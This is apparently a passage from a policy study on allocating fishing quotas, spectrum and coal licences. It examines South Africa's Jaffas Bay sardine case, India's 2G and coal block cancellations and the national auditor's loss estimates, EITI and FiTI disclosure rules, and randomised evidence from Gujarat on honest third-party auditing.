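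By the time of the hearing, the company had narrowed its case to one small part of the transformation score, corporate social investment, which is a company's spending on community projects. The general policy had listed this as a percentage of turnover. The delegated authority found applicants' percentages unreliable, and some of them not credible, so it scored each applicant by comparing the amount it spent in rand with the category average. This method favours big companies. A company with a turnover of R20 million that gives away 4% spends R800,000, while one with a turnover of R500 million that gives away 1% spends R5 million and scores higher. Jaffas Bay got 6 points out of 9.

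During the appeal the department's assessment team rescored the company and sent the minister a report with two changes:

1. On a different transformation question, assessors had wrongly compared Jaffas Bay with applicants in all three categories instead of only its own. Correcting this raised its score from 9 to 11 out of 24. The question made up 10% of the transformation section, which made up 15% of the total, so the company's contribution from it rose from 9/24 × 1.5 = 0.56 to 11/24 × 1.5 = 0.69 percentage points, a gain of 0.13.
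2. The team went back to percentages of turnover for social investment, with 3 points for each year in which a company spent more than 1%. Jaffas Bay said it had spent 3.37%, 4.16% and 2% in the three years, so it earned the full 9 points. This added 1.0 percentage point to its total.

The new total was 50.31%, and the report concluded that the company should get a right. In her decision, Creecy reproduced the report's reasoning and stated that she would "uphold these adjustments", but she left the social investment score at 6 and refused the right. Her amended total of 49.46% is also odd, because the first correction alone would give 49.31%. The judgment mentions an error in one more question but does not show how much it was worth.

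Creecy's lawyers argued that she had accepted the first change and rejected the second. But the department's own affidavit had said that she noticed the rand method could disadvantage small companies and that Jaffas Bay's score was re-evaluated by percentage. The day before the hearing, the department asked to correct the affidavit to say that the delegated authority, not the minister, had noticed the problem. Mantame refused to admit the correction and thought it was meant to protect the minister's reputation.

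The court set the decision aside because the minister had changed scores without explaining how, and because her result did not match her own finding about small companies. The department could not make up for the missing explanation by producing formulas in court that were not in the original decision. Mantame did not find corruption, nothing in the judgment suggests it, and a muddled appeal process is enough to explain the facts.

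Jaffas Bay had asked the court to grant the right directly, with 0.9132% of the sardine catch. Mantame declined because allocating fish takes expertise and involves policy, and because the court did not know how much of the reserved catch was left. The case went back to the minister, who could in principle refuse the company again with a better explanation. The criteria therefore restrained the minister only by forcing a new decision three years after the first.

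### Why written reasons matter

Jaffas Bay would have had little to show a judge without the scoresheet and the minister's written decision. South Africa's constitution gives people the right to written reasons when an official decision harms their rights. If an official fails to give adequate reasons, the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act requires a court to presume that the decision had no good reason unless the official proves otherwise. Namibia's fisheries law has no such rule.

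An official who takes a bribe can still write down a respectable reason, but he then has to stick to it. If he says that company B won because of its investment, the losers can compare B's investment with their own, and he can't claim a year later that B's location decided it. Written reasons also ease the problem of proof that Justice Rand raised in *Roncarelli*. Jaffas Bay did not need to prove an improper purpose, because the stated reasons failed to support the result.

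Reasons are most useful when they are specific to the applicant. A company can learn from a general document how much weight experience carries, but it needs its own scoresheet to see that the assessor counted eight years when it had fished for twelve. The minister argued that her department had put its scoring spreadsheets online and that Jaffas Bay could have asked for more. Mantame still held that the decision itself should have explained the changes.

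### The rest of the round

Jaffas Bay was one of many cases. According to Mantame, applicants sought judicial review 22 times over sardine and anchovy alone. The Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment on finalisation of small pelagic appeals* (2025) confirms that most ended in court orders requiring the minister to reconsider. The department had hoped to finish by 29 August 2025 but postponed the deadline to 30 October.

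Other fisheries had similar trouble. Maritime Review's *Squid served up in South African courts* reports that the High Court set aside the June 2023 squid appeal decisions in a case brought by one company and 40 others. In *Puffin Fishing CC v Minister of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment*, decided by Cloete (2024), two tuna companies also asked the court to overturn decisions and grant them relief directly. Mantame quotes that judgment to support the view that a court would breach the separation of powers if it set the terms of a tuna right itself.

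Creecy's successor, Dion George, gave the most drastic official verdict. In the Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *Minister Dion George on upholding transparency and accountability in fishing rights allocation*, he announced that he would ask the court to set aside the sardine and anchovy decisions made by his own department's delegated authority and by the former minister. He had concluded that he could not rescore the appeals fairly without first correcting the original errors. Existing allocations would stand in the meantime.

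There was a precedent for this step. The South African Government has reported that in August 2022 the High Court, at Creecy's own request, set aside the small-scale fishing rights awarded in the Western Cape between 2016 and 2019. Communities had complained that the process was unfair and inaccurate.

George left office before filing his application. Feike's *The Fisheries Minister's Small Pelagic Review Application* (2026), a blog post by an adviser to fishing companies, reports that George's successor, Willie Aucamp, had filed it by March 2026. Feike appears to be the advocate who represented Jaffas Bay, and he is openly hostile to the ministers, so his account calls for some caution. He says the application would undo rights held by some 160 companies, including new entrants that have borrowed money and hired staff in reliance on a fifteen-year right. An earlier post, Feike's *The Non-Existent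 Small Pelagic Review Application by Minister Dion George* (2026), says that the self-review leaves out Creecy's decisions on existing sardine rights holders. It also describes a November 2025 hearing for which the minister's lawyers were still preparing to defend refusals, apparently unaware that George had in effect conceded them days before.

The disputes have outlasted Aucamp too. In September 2026, *South African fishing sector faces quota, court and cold chain pressure* (Ephraim, 2026) described a new minister, David Maynier, taking over a sector still under pressure from the courts.

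### What EITI and FiTI ask governments to publish

South Africa's losing applicants enforced the rules because they had money at stake. Journalists, campaigners and members of parliament can do some of this work as well, if they can see the awards. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), in which governments, companies and civil society groups agree on disclosure rules for oil, gas and mining, covers awards in requirement 2.2 of its standard. For the licences awarded or transferred in the reporting period, a member country must disclose:

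- how the process worked, and the technical and financial criteria;
- who received the licence, including the members of any consortium;
- any material deviation from the legal rules on awards and transfers;
- the list of applicants and the bid criteria, where there was a bidding round.

The third item is unusual because it requires a government to report its own breaches. A minister who sold a licence is unlikely to report it. But if officials certify that there were no deviations and a leaked file later shows one, they have made a false statement as well as a bad award. The rule also helps in the more ordinary case where an office skipped a step because it was short of time. Its main weakness is that EITI requires countries to disclose their criteria but not to have good ones, so a country can comply by accurately reporting that the minister decides at his own discretion.

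The Fisheries Transparency Initiative (FiTI) does a similar job for fishing. Under its standard, governments should publish their fisheries laws, the kinds of fishing rights and who may grant them, their agreements with foreign fleets, and a register of the large vessels allowed to fish. Countries can start with incomplete records if they admit the gaps and improve over time. With both the rules and the vessel list public, outsiders could make the kind of check that Namibia's closed records prevented.

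Disclosure of beneficial owners makes the other records much more informative. Suppose three companies with different names each win 1,000 tonnes under a rule that no one may hold more than 1,500. The award list alone shows no breach, but a register of beneficial owners could show that one man owns all three. The register can also reveal that an official's brother is among the winners, or that a "locally owned" company belongs to a foreign fleet. EITI's standard therefore requires companies that hold or apply for extractive licences to disclose their beneficial owners and to identify any who hold prominent public positions. FiTI is less demanding, and mainly asks a country to explain its rules on beneficial ownership and its progress toward a public register.

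If companies must name only owners with more than 25%, five partners with 20% each can all stay off the register, even if one is the minister's cousin. EITI encourages countries to set the disclosure threshold at 10% or lower. Owners can also avoid disclosure by using a nominee, who holds the shares in his own name and passes on the profits. Detecting this requires comparing the register with bank records or interviewing the supposed owner.

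### Has anyone measured an effect?

No published study seems to have measured whether allocation criteria reduce corrupt awards of fishing rights or mining licences. Researchers have compared countries before and after they joined EITI, with mixed results, but they mostly used national corruption ratings, which are a poor measure of corruption in licensing. Countries that chose to join may also have been improving anyway.

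South Africa's court cases show that applicants can use published scores to overturn decisions, but not how often officials were tempted to favour someone and decided against it. A rise in lawsuits could mean that decisions have become worse or that errors have become easier to see.

The published scores could be used for a better test. If officials were adjusting marks for favoured companies, unusually many politically connected applicants should score just above the pass mark, and few just below it. The test would need reliable data on who owns the companies, and nobody appears to have tried it for this round. For now, the case for criteria rests on reasoning about how they should restrain officials and on individual cases.

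### Criteria that fit one applicant, or fit anyone

A ministry can publish its criteria on time, apply them exactly and still pick the winner by requiring something that only one company has. Publication lets competitors object only if they notice the requirement, and by the time applications open it may be too late to change it. The remedy is to publish the criteria in draft and require the drafters to explain how each one serves the purpose of the law and state how many companies could currently meet it. If only one could, the ministry should have to defend the requirement before receiving any bids. South Africa's general policy takes a first step by committing the minister to announce how she will consult on the policies and application forms.

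Bias towards existing holders is harder to judge. In the first sardine decisions, 46 of 80 Category A applicants succeeded, compared with 6 of 164 in the other two categories combined, and Category A received nearly 93% of the catch allocated. Scoring applicants on years of experience and past landings favours companies that already had rights. But these companies also have the boats and factories, and the Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *Policy on the Allocation and Management of Small Pelagic Commercial Fishing Rights* (2021) aimed to rebuild a depleted sardine stock, so there was little to give newcomers. Scoring the categories separately helps only if the government openly decides how much of the catch each category should get.

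Vague factors, such as the "socio-economic concerns" on Namibia's list, give the official room in the opposite way, because any applicant can be said to meet them. A ministry can replace such phrases with things it can count, such as permanent jobs or the wage bill. Countable measures can have flaws too, as Jaffas Bay's social investment score showed. The percentages were fairer but hard to verify, while the amounts in rand favoured big companies. Where no good measure exists, it is probably better to keep a factor that needs judgement, give it a small weight, and make the assessor write down the facts behind the score. A factor worth 3% of the total can decide a close case, but it can't put a weak applicant ahead of a strong one.

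### Companies that exist to tick boxes

Detailed criteria create a market for companies that meet them on paper. South African officials use the term "paper quota" when an applicant intends to sell or transfer its quota without sharing the risks of fishing. In "fronting," a related abuse, a company that appears to qualify applies on behalf of people who do not. Namgomar, the Angolan company in the Fishrot case, would fit both descriptions if the allegations are true.

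The Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment tries to check that applicants meet its criteria in practice and not only on paper. Under its 2021 policy, it asks them for bank statements, accounts, lists of assets and staff, and a fishing plan, where applicable. It excludes former rights holders who never landed any fish. When it scores black ownership, it counts only shares that carry unrestricted voting rights and a real economic interest. A company and its subsidiary cannot each hold a right in the same fishery. A verification team can interview shareholders and inspect vessels.

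These checks work best on companies with a track record. An honest newcomer may have no landings, no boat and few staff, but so may a shell company, and a consultant can write a convincing business plan for either. The policy partly addresses this by allowing the department to revoke a right that its holder fails to use in the first two years. But a shell company could meet that condition by having another company's boat catch the fish, so inspectors would also need to find out who receives the proceeds.

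### Lawsuits that delay every award

Rules that applicants can enforce in court give them more to sue about. Litigation over South African fishing rights is older than the current scoring system. Davis (2005) reports that a company unhappy with its 2002 sardine allocation was still in court in July 2005, the year its rights ended. The December 2013 round drew 928 appeals, and the ministry announced only two years later that it had finished processing them, according to SAnews' *All 2013 fishing rights appeals processed* (2015). In January 2017, SAnews' *Minister disturbed by fishing interdict* (2017) reported that one company had won a court order barring all 27 rights holders from a fishery worth R300 million a year until the court could hear its full case.

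Delay can favor existing rights holders, because governments usually extend old rights that expire before the new round is settled so that boats can keep working. The minister at the time, Senzeni Zokwana, complained in 2015 that such extensions benefit only those who already hold rights, while others who have waited ten years have to wait longer. An existing holder who expects to lose quota in the new round may therefore gain from a lawsuit even if it eventually fails.

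Part of the delay in Jaffas Bay's case came before it reached the courts. The company appealed to the minister in April 2022 and waited almost 20 months for an answer. The court ruled 18 months after the minister published her reasons. Better records would have shortened both stages and might have made the court case unnecessary.

A licensing body can also limit the disruption from one successful challenge. South Africa reserved 10% of the sardine catch for appeals, and the general policy lets the department reduce everyone else's share if such a reserve runs out. If Jaffas Bay had won its 0.9132% this way, a holder with 1,000 tonnes would have lost about 9 tonnes, which is much less disruptive than cancelling the round. Reducing shares becomes difficult when dozens of applicants win at once, because each new share changes all the others. The department has cited this as a reason for deciding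 the reconsidered appeals together.

Scoring mistakes are easiest to correct before rights are awarded. The general policy allows the delegated authority to publish provisional lists and invite comments, but does not require it. If every applicant had received a draft scoresheet with the formula and a few weeks to point out mistakes, the department could have learned that it had compared Jaffas Bay with the wrong companies before it awarded anyone a fifteen-year right.

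## Can auditors and courts undo a bad allocation?

South African judges sent disputed fishing awards back to the minister. India's Supreme Court went further in disputes over mobile-phone frequencies and coal, cancelling nearly every licence issued through a flawed process. The Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, had already published critical reports on both allocations. By the time the Court acted, companies had built phone networks and opened mines, so cancelling the licences was expensive.

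Indian documents count money in crores. One crore is 10 million rupees, or about US$220,000 at the 2010 exchange rate.

### How the telecoms minister rearranged the queue

In 2007 a company needed a separate licence for each of India's 22 service areas where it wanted to run a mobile network. Each licence also gave it a place in the queue for spectrum, the radio frequencies that carry calls. Licences for all 22 areas cost 1,658 crore rupees. Bidders had set that price in 2001, when the market was new, and the Department of Telecommunications had never updated it. The department processed applications in the order they arrived, and each successful applicant then had about two weeks to provide bank guarantees and pay the fee.

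In the Supreme Court of India's *Centre for Public Interest Litigation v. Union of India*, Justice Singhvi used the government's own papers to trace how the telecoms minister, A. Raja, brought forward the deadline for licence applications, then set an even earlier cutoff after applications had closed. On 24 September 2007 the department had 167 applications, and an official proposed to close the list on 10 October. Raja chose 1 October instead, and the department announced that date. Companies filed 267 applications on the last day alone, bringing the total to 575. On 2 November Raja wrote on the file that only those who had applied by 25 September would receive a letter of intent, the department's provisional offer of a licence. This removed 343 applications that had arrived before the announced deadline. Some property companies with no telecoms experience remained eligible because they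 had applied on 24 September.

Raja told the prime minister that 25 September was the day newspapers reported the deadline. The Delhi High Court saw no rational basis for changing the date, because the department had accepted its regulator's advice not to limit the number of licensees. The public did not learn of the new date until 10 January 2008.

That day the department also announced that the first licence would now go to the first company to meet the conditions in its letter of intent, regardless of when it had applied. Officials gave applicants about 45 minutes' notice to collect their letters, and companies had met the conditions for 78 applications by the end of the day. Some had bank drafts dated before the announcement of the cut-off. The licensees replied that newspapers had already predicted awards in January. Those reports might explain why a company had money ready, but they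 hardly explain why it had prepared to compete on speed before anyone had announced that speed would matter.

Several people in government had objected. The prime minister, Manmohan Singh, asked Raja to consider an auction, and Raja rejected the idea within hours. The law minister wanted a group of ministers to decide. The finance ministry's top official asked how a 2001 price could apply in 2007. He also sat on the Telecom Commission, which was meant to bring other ministries into such decisions, but the telecoms department did not invite him or three other outside members to the October meeting that approved the policy. It then postponed the January meeting, where they could have questioned the price. Because the department controlled the invitations, it could bypass this check without abolishing the commission.

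### The auditor's four estimates

CAG's *Issue of Licences and Allocation of 2G Spectrum* (2010) resulted from repeated complaints about the awards by members of parliament and others. The auditors criticised both rule changes and found that 85 of the 122 new licences had gone to companies that did not meet the department's eligibility conditions. Some had submitted fictitious documents. By the end of 2009, none of the six newcomers to the industry had launched services as their licences required.

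The newspapers paid more attention to the estimated loss. CAG valued a nationwide licence in four ways and subtracted what the government had received. Its totals also cover 35 "dual technology" approvals, which let existing operators use a second mobile standard, and spectrum that nine operators had received beyond their contracts.

| Basis of the estimate | Nationwide licence (crore) | Loss on 122 new licences (crore) | Total loss (crore) |
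|---|---|---|---|
| Offer from an applicant, S Tel | 8,825 | 38,950 | 67,364 |
| 2010 auction of 3G spectrum | 16,750 | 102,498 | 176,645 |
| Sale of shares in Unitech's licence company | 9,100 | 40,442 | 69,626 |
| Sale of shares in Swan Telecom | 7,758 | 33,230 | 57,666 |

S Tel had offered 13,752 crore rupees over ten years, which CAG discounted to a present value of 8,825 crore. The 122 licences had brought in 9,014 crore, about 5.4 times the fee for one nationwide licence, so at S Tel's price they would have brought in about 48,000 crore. The difference is a loss of about 39,000 crore. The highest estimate of the total loss, about US$39 billion, used the price of newer 3G spectrum, on which operators could sell faster data services.

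The telecoms department called these sums hypothetical. It said that S Tel had attached unacceptable conditions to its offer and later withdrawn it, and that 3G prices were the wrong comparison. CAG answered that S Tel withdrew only after two years, when its competitors were already established, and that the regulator itself had found the two kinds of spectrum comparable. CAG called its own figures "presumptive" because only an auction in 2008 could have established the real price. S Tel's offer was also for more spectrum, 6.2 MHz, than the 4.4 MHz the new operators had so far received.

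The share sales are a better clue to the rent, but CAG probably overestimated it. Norway's Telenor paid 6,120 crore for 67.25% of Unitech's licence company, so CAG valued the whole company at 6,120 ÷ 0.6725 = 9,100 crore. The companies presented the deal as an issue of new shares. If so, Telenor's money went into the company, and the 9,100 crore includes it. Without that cash, the company was worth about 2,980 crore. This is 1,300 crore more than a nationwide licence cost, a large gain, but much smaller than the 7,400 crore that CAG's figure implies.

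Kapil Sibal, who succeeded Raja, claimed that the government had made "no loss", according to The Hindu. Governance Now's *CAG submits report on 2G spectrum to FinMin* reports that the department argued an auditor could not count a lawful policy as a loss. A government may reasonably give up revenue to bring in competitors and make calls cheaper, but this does not justify giving the benefit to companies that failed the eligibility tests.

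Critics found support in the November 2012 auction, in which the government sold some of the spectrum it had taken back. The auction raised about 9,407 crore, against the 28,000 crore expected at the minimum price, according to LIRNEasia's *Increasing role of auditors general and control authorities in telecom policy* (2013). CAG suspected a cartel, while LIRNEasia blamed high minimum prices. Either way, the auction is weak evidence of the spectrum's value in 2008, because much of the spectrum went unsold and the industry had changed greatly in four years. CAG itself concluded that the existence of a loss "cannot be denied" but that its size "could be debated".

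### Why the Court cancelled 122 licences

Campaign groups, retired officials and the politician Subramanian Swamy asked the Supreme Court to cancel the licences, which it did on 2 February 2012. Singhvi held that the state owns natural resources as a trustee for the people, and that Article 14 of the constitution, the equality clause, requires it to distribute them by a fair and transparent method. He found that Raja had "wanted to favour some companies at the cost of the Public Exchequer".

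The judges also objected to first come, first served in principle. Someone with a contact in the ministry can learn that a licence is about to become available and apply before anyone else knows, so an official can still pick the winner by tipping off one applicant.

The Court declined to rely on the CAG's findings because parliamentary committees were still examining them. It based its decision on the documents in the case, so it did not have to choose between the four estimates. The licences would lapse after four months, and the regulator would recommend terms for an auction. The Court ordered three companies that had sold shares at a large profit to pay costs of 5 crore rupees each, and four others to pay half a crore each.

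### Does the constitution require auctions?

Singhvi had written that the state is "duty bound to adopt the method of auction" when it transfers natural resources. Taken literally, this rule would have made many ordinary awards of land, water and minerals unlawful. The government asked the Court to reconsider and then withdrew the request, according to the Parliament of India. Meanwhile, the president used a constitutional power to ask the Court for an advisory opinion.

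Five judges of the Supreme Court of India replied in September 2012, in *Special Reference No.1 of 2012*. They read the earlier statement as applying only to spectrum and held that the constitution does not require auctions for every natural resource. A government may choose another method, such as one that serves a social purpose, and a court will review whether that method is fair, transparent and non-discriminatory. The judges warned that giving scarce resources to profit-seeking companies without competition may still be arbitrary. They did not restore the cancelled licences.

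The opinion left some doubt about spectrum. Scroll's *Centre asks SC to modify 2G verdict to allow spectrum assignment* reports that in 2024 the government asked the Court to modify the 2012 judgment to let it assign some frequencies without an auction.

### How the coal committee chose

India nationalised its coal mines in the 1970s but later let power, steel and cement companies mine coal for their own plants. From July 1993, a screening committee of officials from the coal ministry, other ministries, the coal states and the state mining company recommended who should get each coal block. The winners paid royalties on the coal but nothing for the block. The ministry also gave blocks directly to state-owned companies, which it called the "government dispensation route".

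The committee's criteria did not rank the applicants, so it could pick any that qualified. In a passage quoted by the economics writer Vivek Kaul, P. C. Parakh, who became the ministry's top official in 2004, recalled that several applicants usually met the criteria for each block. CAG's *Allocation of Coal Blocks and Augmentation of Coal Production* (2012) criticised the committee for leaving no record of how it had compared them.

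CAG also blamed the government for moving slowly to competitive bidding. Officials proposed bidding on 28 June 2004, but it did not take effect until February 2012, after the government had allocated 142 blocks, according to Down To Earth's *Private firms made windfall gain*.

The auditors estimated that private companies would gain about 186,000 crore rupees. They took the average price of coal from the state company's opencast mines in 2010–11, 1,028 rupees a tonne, and subtracted an average production cost of 583 rupees and a financing cost of 150. They multiplied the remaining 295 rupees a tonne by the roughly 6.28 billion tonnes that the companies could extract.

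Singh, who had held the coal portfolio for part of the period, disputed the estimate in parliament. In *The Prime Minister made a statement on Performance Audit Report*, he argued that costs vary greatly from mine to mine and that the private blocks were generally harder to work than the state company's. He added that the government would recover part of the gain in tax, and that several coal-producing states had opposed bidding. The estimate also counted profits from decades of mining as if the companies would receive them at once. If they mined the coal evenly over 30 years, a 10% discount rate would reduce the 186,000 crore to a present value of about 58,000 crore. CAG had discounted S Tel's payments in the spectrum report, so its two headline figures are not comparable.

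The Supreme Court of India ruled in *Manohar Lal Sharma v. The Principal Secretary* on 25 August 2014. According to TaxGuru, Chief Justice Lodha and two colleagues reviewed the committee's 36 meetings and found that it had been inconsistent and had often acted without any material to support its choices. They held the committee's awards and the direct awards to state companies arbitrary and illegal. The lack of an auction was not the reason, because the judges followed the advisory opinion and rejected the argument that the constitution required one. TERI's *The Mineral Development and Regulation Framework in India* reprints that passage. The committee would have had a much better defence if it had scored the applicants, applied the same rules at each meeting and recorded its reasons.

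A month later the Court cancelled almost all the awards made from 1993 to 2011, a total of 204 blocks by the CAG's later count. Four blocks survived: two that supplied a power project awarded by competitive bidding, and two that state-owned companies were operating themselves.

### Unlawful awards and unproven crimes

Prosecutors accused Raja of conspiring to favour Swan and Unitech, and alleged that companies linked to Swan's promoters had sent 200 crore rupees to a television channel connected with his party. Raja spent 15 months in jail before getting bail. On 21 December 2017 a special judge, O. P. Saini, acquitted him and all the other defendants. Saini wrote that he had waited about seven years for legally admissible evidence and received none. The Central Bureau of Investigation, which had brought the main case, appealed in 2018, and the Delhi High Court agreed in March 2024 to hear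 the appeal.

The Supreme Court and the trial judge were answering different questions, so the acquittals were not proof that nothing had gone wrong in 2008, although some of Raja's supporters took them that way. To cancel the licences, the Court needed to find that the process was arbitrary, and it could establish from documents that a minister had moved a deadline after companies had applied, without a good reason. Saini could convict Raja of a bribery conspiracy only if it was proved beyond reasonable doubt that he had agreed with others to break the law and that the money was a payment for licences. The Supreme Court had said that its observations should not prejudice the accused, and that the trial judge should decide the case without being influenced by its judgment.

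Still, the outcomes are hard to fully reconcile. Singhvi wrote about Raja's motives as well as the process. He could have left the motives to the criminal court, because moving the deadline would have been unlawful whatever the motive.

Loop Telecom, one of the companies that lost its licences, later tried to use an acquittal to recover its entry fee of 1,454.94 crore rupees. The Supreme Court of India (2022) refused, holding that the acquittal did not alter the 2012 findings and that a company that had benefited from the unlawful process could not reclaim its payment. The coal prosecutions have had mixed results, including the 2017 conviction of a former head of the coal ministry, H. C. Gupta, over one block.

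### What late cancellation cost

At least one of the companies that lost spectrum licences had also been harmed by the rule changes. Idea, a mobile operator, applied in 2006. The department was supposed to decide within 30 days, but it left the application pending and then let companies that applied in 2007 overtake Idea. The Court recognised this by not ordering Idea to pay costs, but it cancelled the licences Idea had received in 2008 along with the rest.

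One licensee told the Court that it had spent 6,000 crore. Outside investors had also put in money, including Telenor, which invested in Unitech's company between March 2009 and February 2010. Within days of the judgment, Nishith Desai Associates' *Supreme Court Cancels 122 Telecom Licenses With Good Intentions* (2012) considered whether foreign investors could bring claims under investment treaties. An order freezing share sales and new spectrum grants until the courts had finished would have prevented much of this loss. S Tel had sued over the moved deadline in 2008, and a High Court judge declared the change arbitrary in July 2009, while Telenor was still paying in instalments. But that case concerned only S Tel's own applications, and the other licences stayed in force for another two and a half years.

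In the coal case, the judgment came 21 years after the committee's first meeting. The companies asked the Court to examine each block separately, and pointed to the power stations and steelworks they had built to use the coal. The Court declined. It cancelled 162 blocks immediately and gave 42 that were producing or ready to produce until 31 March 2015. The holders of those 42 also had to pay 295 rupees for every tonne they had ever extracted, which was CAG's estimate of the average profit. A company with a poor mine that made 100 rupees a tonne therefore owed the same per tonne as one that made 500, the weakness Singh had pointed out. Punjab's state electricity board had drawn coal from one of these blocks for years, and the Supreme Court of India (2021) was still dealing with the consequences of its loss seven years after the ruling.

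Cancelling everything is quicker than holding hundreds of separate hearings, and it gives future buyers a reason to check how a company obtained its licence before they invest. It also frees the resource for a new award, and the first coal auctions, in 2015, drew high bids. But the Court could have distinguished between holders. Cancellation seems right for the companies that never met the eligibility conditions, whatever they had spent. The Court could have let an eligible company that had applied honestly keep its licence if the company paid the difference between the old fee and a market price. It would then have had to settle on a price, which it had avoided doing, though an auction of some of the cancelled spectrum could have set one.

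Courts elsewhere have chosen milder remedies. In the Namsov case, Namibia's High Court declared the quotas unlawful but let the favoured companies keep them. India's approach prevents that, but it does more harm the longer a case takes.

### What the auditor needed

The CAG could not cancel a licence, fine a company or dismiss a minister. Its influence depended on its independence, its access to files and the publication of its reports.

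India's constitution protects the Comptroller and Auditor General from the ministers whose departments the office examines. The president appoints the auditor, and parliament can remove the auditor only by the procedure for removing a Supreme Court judge. The office is also separate from the telecoms and coal ministries, so the people it criticised had no say over its staff or promotions.

Auditors who checked only that each licensee had paid its fee would have found little wrong, because the fee itself was the problem. CAG's staff read the minister's correspondence, the legal advice and the register of when each application arrived, which let them compare the order in which companies applied with the order in which they got licences. CAG thanked the telecoms department for its co-operation, but the law also entitles it to demand records. Namibia's fisheries law gave its Auditor-General a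 much narrower task.

Publication made the findings hard to suppress. Under Article 151 of the constitution, the CAG's reports go to the president, who has them laid before parliament. When the spectrum report appeared in November 2010, the deputy auditor, Rekha Gupta, said that further action was up to parliament's Public Accounts Committee (Sachdeva, 2010, *PAC will act on CAG report*). Politicians on such a committee may want to protect their own party, but once a report is public, others can use it too. The petitioners in the spectrum case relied heavily on the CAG's report, though the judges then set it aside. Singhvi credited citizens and campaign groups, writing that without their vigilance the country would never have known what had happened.

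An auditor can also lose support by appearing to make policy. CAG said it accepted the government's right to set licensing policy and was examining only how officials had carried it out. Its findings on ineligible companies and the moved deadline fit that description well, because they measured the department's conduct against its own rules. The loss estimates were easier to attack because they compared the awards with an auction the government had decided not to hold.

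## Which kinds of audit change behaviour?

India's national auditor reported on the spectrum and coal awards after companies had invested in them. An audit does more good if officials expect it and behave better from the start, and economists have run large field studies to test whether they do. The four most useful studies covered polluting factories, village roads and town halls. None covered the award of fishing quotas, mining blocks or any other resource licence, so their results apply to licensing only by analogy, and the analogy is closer in some cases than in others.

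### How audits limit a regulator

An allocation auditor checks whether an award followed the licensing body's own rules by rescoring the applications against the published criteria, comparing the results with the original scoresheets, and checking the dates and the winners' eligibility. A minister who wants to favour a company then has to falsify the file as well as sign the award, and will probably need help from staff who could later reveal it.

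A compliance auditor from outside the ministry checks the licence holder and also limits the regulator. Suppose a company with a quota of 2,000 tonnes of fish lands 2,600. If only the ministry's inspectors weigh the catch, a minister who favours the company can have them write down 2,000. If an independent firm weighs it and the figure becomes public, the minister has to explain why he did nothing. The same records protect a company the minister dislikes, because if it landed only 1,900 tonnes and he tries to cancel its licence for overfishing, it can show a court the independent figure.

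This protection works only if the company has its own copy of the report. Even then, the minister can punish one company's proven breach and forgive another's, and outsiders will notice only if the ministry publishes its penalties alongside the breaches.

### When does abuse pay?

The usual theory of deterrence treats corruption as a gamble. In *Monitoring Corruption*, his study of Indonesian road projects, Olken (2007) traces the idea back at least to the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, who argued in 1974 that the right mix of monitoring and punishment can control it. In symbols, abuse pays while

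g > p × F

where g is the official's gain, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty, including the value he puts on his job and his liberty. In words, abuse pays while the gain exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty.

Detection matters only if a penalty follows, so p is the product of three chances: that an auditor examines the award, that the audit then finds the abuse, and that the finding leads to a penalty. Suppose a company offers a minister 1 million for a quota, and he would regard punishment as a loss of 4 million. If the three chances are 50%, 50% and 20%, then p is 5% and the expected penalty is 200,000, far less than the bribe. If parliament orders an audit of every award, the expected penalty rises only to 400,000. To deter him, more than half of the auditors' findings would also have to lead to punishment.

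The formula leaves out honesty and shame, and officials can only guess at p. It also assumes the auditor is honest. Olken points out that if auditors take bribes too, extra audits may only move money from one official to another. An auditor, like the official, has to weigh his gain from lying against his risk of getting caught.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they check

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. The High Court created the system in 1996 because the regulator's own inspections seemed to have failed. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor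 who filed false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that turned out to be subject to the audit rule. They randomly put 233 in the treatment group and left 240 under the old system. For the treatment group they made four changes:

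1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditors' pay came from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about US$900), which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges went back, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

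Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the control group, whose auditors did not know this might happen. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. A suspiciously high share of the auditors' readings, 73%, fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Control plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of doing one properly, so some auditors probably never took the samples.

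The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported plants as compliant 18 percentage points less often under the new ones. The same firms could evidently audit honestly once the plants no longer chose and paid them and someone checked their results.

Treated plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This figure depends partly on a few very dirty control plants and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters.

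Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped, but this was not a randomised comparison. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other, and that a higher fee would do little without the repeat visits because an auditor could keep the money and still invent the readings. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires which found that better pay reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. They also warn that over a longer period the engineering colleges might start to collude with the auditors.

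These results should carry over fairly well to compliance audits of licence holders, at least where a second auditor can repeat the measurement. A fishing company that hires its own observers gives them the same reason to be lenient. A government could instead fund observers through a levy on every company, assign them by lottery and have a second team reweigh some of the landings. The second team would have to weigh the fish before it is sold, whereas in Gujarat a typical repeat visit came ten days after the first.

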